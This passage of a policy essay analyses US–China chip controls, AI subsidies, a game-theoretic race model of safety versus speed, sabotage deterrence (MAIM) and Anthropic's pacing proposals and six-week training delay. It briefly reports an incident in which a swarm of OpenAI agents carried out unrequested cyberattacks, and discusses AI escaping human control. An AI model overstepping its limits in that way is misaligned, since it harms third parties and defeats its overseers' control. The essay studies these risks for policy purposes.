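The United States therefore made real concessions but kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Allowing H20 sales was the concession closest to AI compute, but retaliation may not fully explain it, since Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it. The April controls were also a response to tariffs, so they are better evidence that China can hurt American manufacturers than that it will do so over every chip rule.

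China's controls have the same weakness as the American ones, which is that they encourage customers to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If that kind of investment succeeds, the next Chinese cut-off will do less damage.

### Public money on both sides

Both governments also subsidise chipmaking. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. China opened the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The fund began in 2014, so China would probably have subsidised its chipmakers even without the 2022 controls.

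Governments also subsidise AI itself. According to Aaronson, American public spending on AI research grew from $2.45 billion in 2021 to an estimated $3.1 billion in 2024, and in 2024 Saudi Arabia announced plans to invest $40 billion in AI developers at home and abroad. When such policies help one country at others' expense, Aaronson calls them "beggar thy neighbour", a term the economist Joan Robinson applied to the trade policies of the 1930s. She names American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital as an extreme example.

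By that definition, withholding chips is worse than a subsidy, which at least lowers prices for customers elsewhere. Aaronson is more concerned that these policies erode trust. Trust matters in the repeated example because a government that no longer expects the other side to return its restraint loses nothing by abandoning its own.

### A race between safety and speed

A race to build advanced AI may endanger people as well as reduce profits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team that makes the most progress builds the AI. The chance that the AI is safe equals that team's safety level, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone.

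A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is its enmity towards the winner. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it minds another team's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by L and chooses a safety level s, which is the probability that its win avoids disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rival, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − L, so overtaking is worth less than s − L to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than L/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses L/e, or full safety if L is larger than e.

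Closer competition makes the lead L smaller and a disaster more likely. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two of n teams averages 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster averages 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These figures are much too crude to be forecasts, but they show why adding teams can be dangerous.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to cut safety, but a leader that sees a rival close behind has to lower its safety level to match the rival's.

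### A longer lead against an angrier rival

A chip control can lengthen the lead, L, but it can also increase the rival's enmity, e. In the table, full safety sets a team back 12 months, so a six-month lead is an L of 0.5. The last column shows what letting the leader win is worth to the follower, on the model's scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | Lead | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Value to the follower |
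|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chip control | 6 months | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.33 |
| Control, enmity unchanged | 8 months | 0.6 | 1 | 0% | 0.40 |
| Control, enmity rises somewhat | 8 months | 0.8 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.17 |
| Control, enmity rises to the maximum | 8 months | 1.0 | 0.67 | 33% | 0 |

In the model, two more months of lead remove the danger entirely if enmity stays the same, but the leader is no safer than before if enmity also rises by a third. The follower's safety level also falls from 0.33 to 0.17, which matters if the follower wins.

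The original model leaves out sabotage, but it is easy to add. Suppose an attack on the leader's data centres is worth 0.2 to the follower, allowing for the chance that it fails or starts a war. The follower would then attack only in the last two cases, because in the first two it gains more by letting the leader win. A control can therefore provoke an attack even if it leaves the leader's safety level unchanged.

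Nobody can measure enmity precisely, but one account from inside a Chinese developer suggests how it works. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year. Liu keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same models anyway. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI cheaply, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. This is one person's view, and his complaint is more about American companies' intentions than about chips.

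The leader also has rivals at home. Suppose a second American developer is two months behind and has an enmity of only 0.3. The leader's safety level then cannot exceed 0.56, however far behind China is. A chip control doesn't change this limit, so it adds no safety unless something also restrains the race between American companies.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) has reason to interfere, because the rival might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else.

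Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state's bid for sole dominance in AI to provoke an attack from rivals, which could range from covert interference with a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

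If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a lead is worth having only until it frightens the rival into attacking, which undermines the case for chip controls meant to produce a decisive lead. They still want governments to track AI chips and stop smuggling, but mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. The United States and China share that aim, so each can pursue it without frightening the other.

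The nuclear analogy is weaker than it looks because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a dangerous training run may look from outside like any other, and developers improve their models in many small steps. A state might therefore strike far too early, or act too late. The recommended openness could also increase the danger, since teams in the race model take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Showing rivals how a data centre guards against accidents would be safer than showing them how close its developer is to a breakthrough.

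As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This precedent is somewhat reassuring because it shows that a state can greatly fear a rival's weapon and still decide that an attack would be worse.

China could sabotage American AI development without attacking data centres or anything else in the United States, because an invasion or blockade of Taiwan could stop the supply of chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

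### Relaxing the rules to keep up

Governments may also respond to a race by loosening their own safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters. Abiri rejects the policy's three assumptions, which are that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers down, and that winning the race makes a country safer.

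He argues that a lead is unlikely to last, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps can understate differences in ability, but his conclusion also holds for the average lag of seven months, which is still a short time for a country to enjoy any gains from abandoning its safeguards.

His case that regulation does little to slow developers is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. Carmakers have years to adapt to an emissions standard, whereas two months of required testing would use up more than a quarter of an AI developer's seven-month lead.

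In his security argument, Abiri expects a lack of rules to lead to more cyberattacks and automated propaganda in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Models built by a country's own developers can cause all of these harms, so a lead over China doesn't protect against them. This is his strongest point because it holds however long the lead lasts.

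A country should adopt good rules that don't slow development, whatever its rivals do. When safeguards do slow development, each government would like the other to adopt them but is reluctant to go first, much as with the subsidies. A lead over the rival could let a country adopt such safeguards without falling behind, and this is the main safety argument for restricting compute.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

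Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made that argument more explicitly than any other head of an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he warned that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

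His plan had three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance.

Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, quotes Amodei's argument that the United States can slow down only as far as its companies are ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. Amodei therefore asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation. In his view, Chinese developers would take the risks that American ones were trying to avoid, and a Chinese lead could let Beijing dominate democracies militarily.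 Anthropic makes a similar case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, urging democracies not to waste their advantage in compute.

This is the argument for a longer lead in the race model. Amodei's second step also addresses the model's other limit, the race between American companies. The proposal is weakest on how the rival would react. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains which abilities the lead has to cover or how large it has to be, and that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey whichever state was ahead.

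Chinese officials treated Amodei's AI slowdown plan as hostile. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was trying to hold China back while admitting he would eventually need its cooperation.

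Zhuang finds that the response outside official statements was more mixed. Many Chinese specialists doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, but some influential ones were worried about the same risks and interested in slowing down. The official attacks focused on what Amodei had written about China and barely addressed the idea of a slower pace. This suggests that the chip controls and the rhetoric around them make an agreement harder to reach but don't rule it out.

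Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei later partly met this objection by asking for legislation that would bind Anthropic too. But a leading company also gains from limits on its Chinese competitors, so its support for chip controls is weak evidence that the controls improve safety.

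### What Anthropic gave up

In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had used its lead to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

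Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when a delay could have alarmed new shareholders.

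The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company should start the training run with better methods than it would have had in November.

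Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. The estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
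|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These effects are small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates come from a single model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland stresses that the ranges around them are wide.

A delay of two to three days uses up about 1% of an eight-month lead over Chinese developers. The six weeks look like a larger sacrifice commercially, since a delay of that length could cost up to $1.5 billion in the earlier example of a model that earned $1 billion a month while it was the best available. Both measures leave out some of the benefit, because the purpose was to prepare better before training began. Stronger security also helps preserve the lead by making the model harder for a rival to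 steal.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous abilities, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

OpenAI's record suggests that companies spend less time on safety as competition tightens. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when it was well ahead of its competitors. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models. Automated tests explain part of the change, but the race model predicts a change in this direction. Most of the competition at the time came from other American companies.

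A binding rule could use more of the lead than voluntary measures have. A 60-day wait that delayed superintelligence by 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. It would use up less if they depend partly on copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The current lead would therefore cover a 60-day rule without tighter chip controls. It would not cover most of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, even though it already reflects four years of controls.

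Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports the three chip bills before Congress that Amodei backs. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He would resume development only if Beijing refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

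Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He and Lifland disagree partly about how hard alignment is and partly about whether China would agree to slow down, and there is little evidence on the second point. Before the American and Chinese governments met in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss the pace of AI development openly. During Xi's state visit that month, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, while the American chip controls stayed in force. A hotline would not commit either side to slowing down, but each could use it to check the other's account of an accident before assuming the worst.
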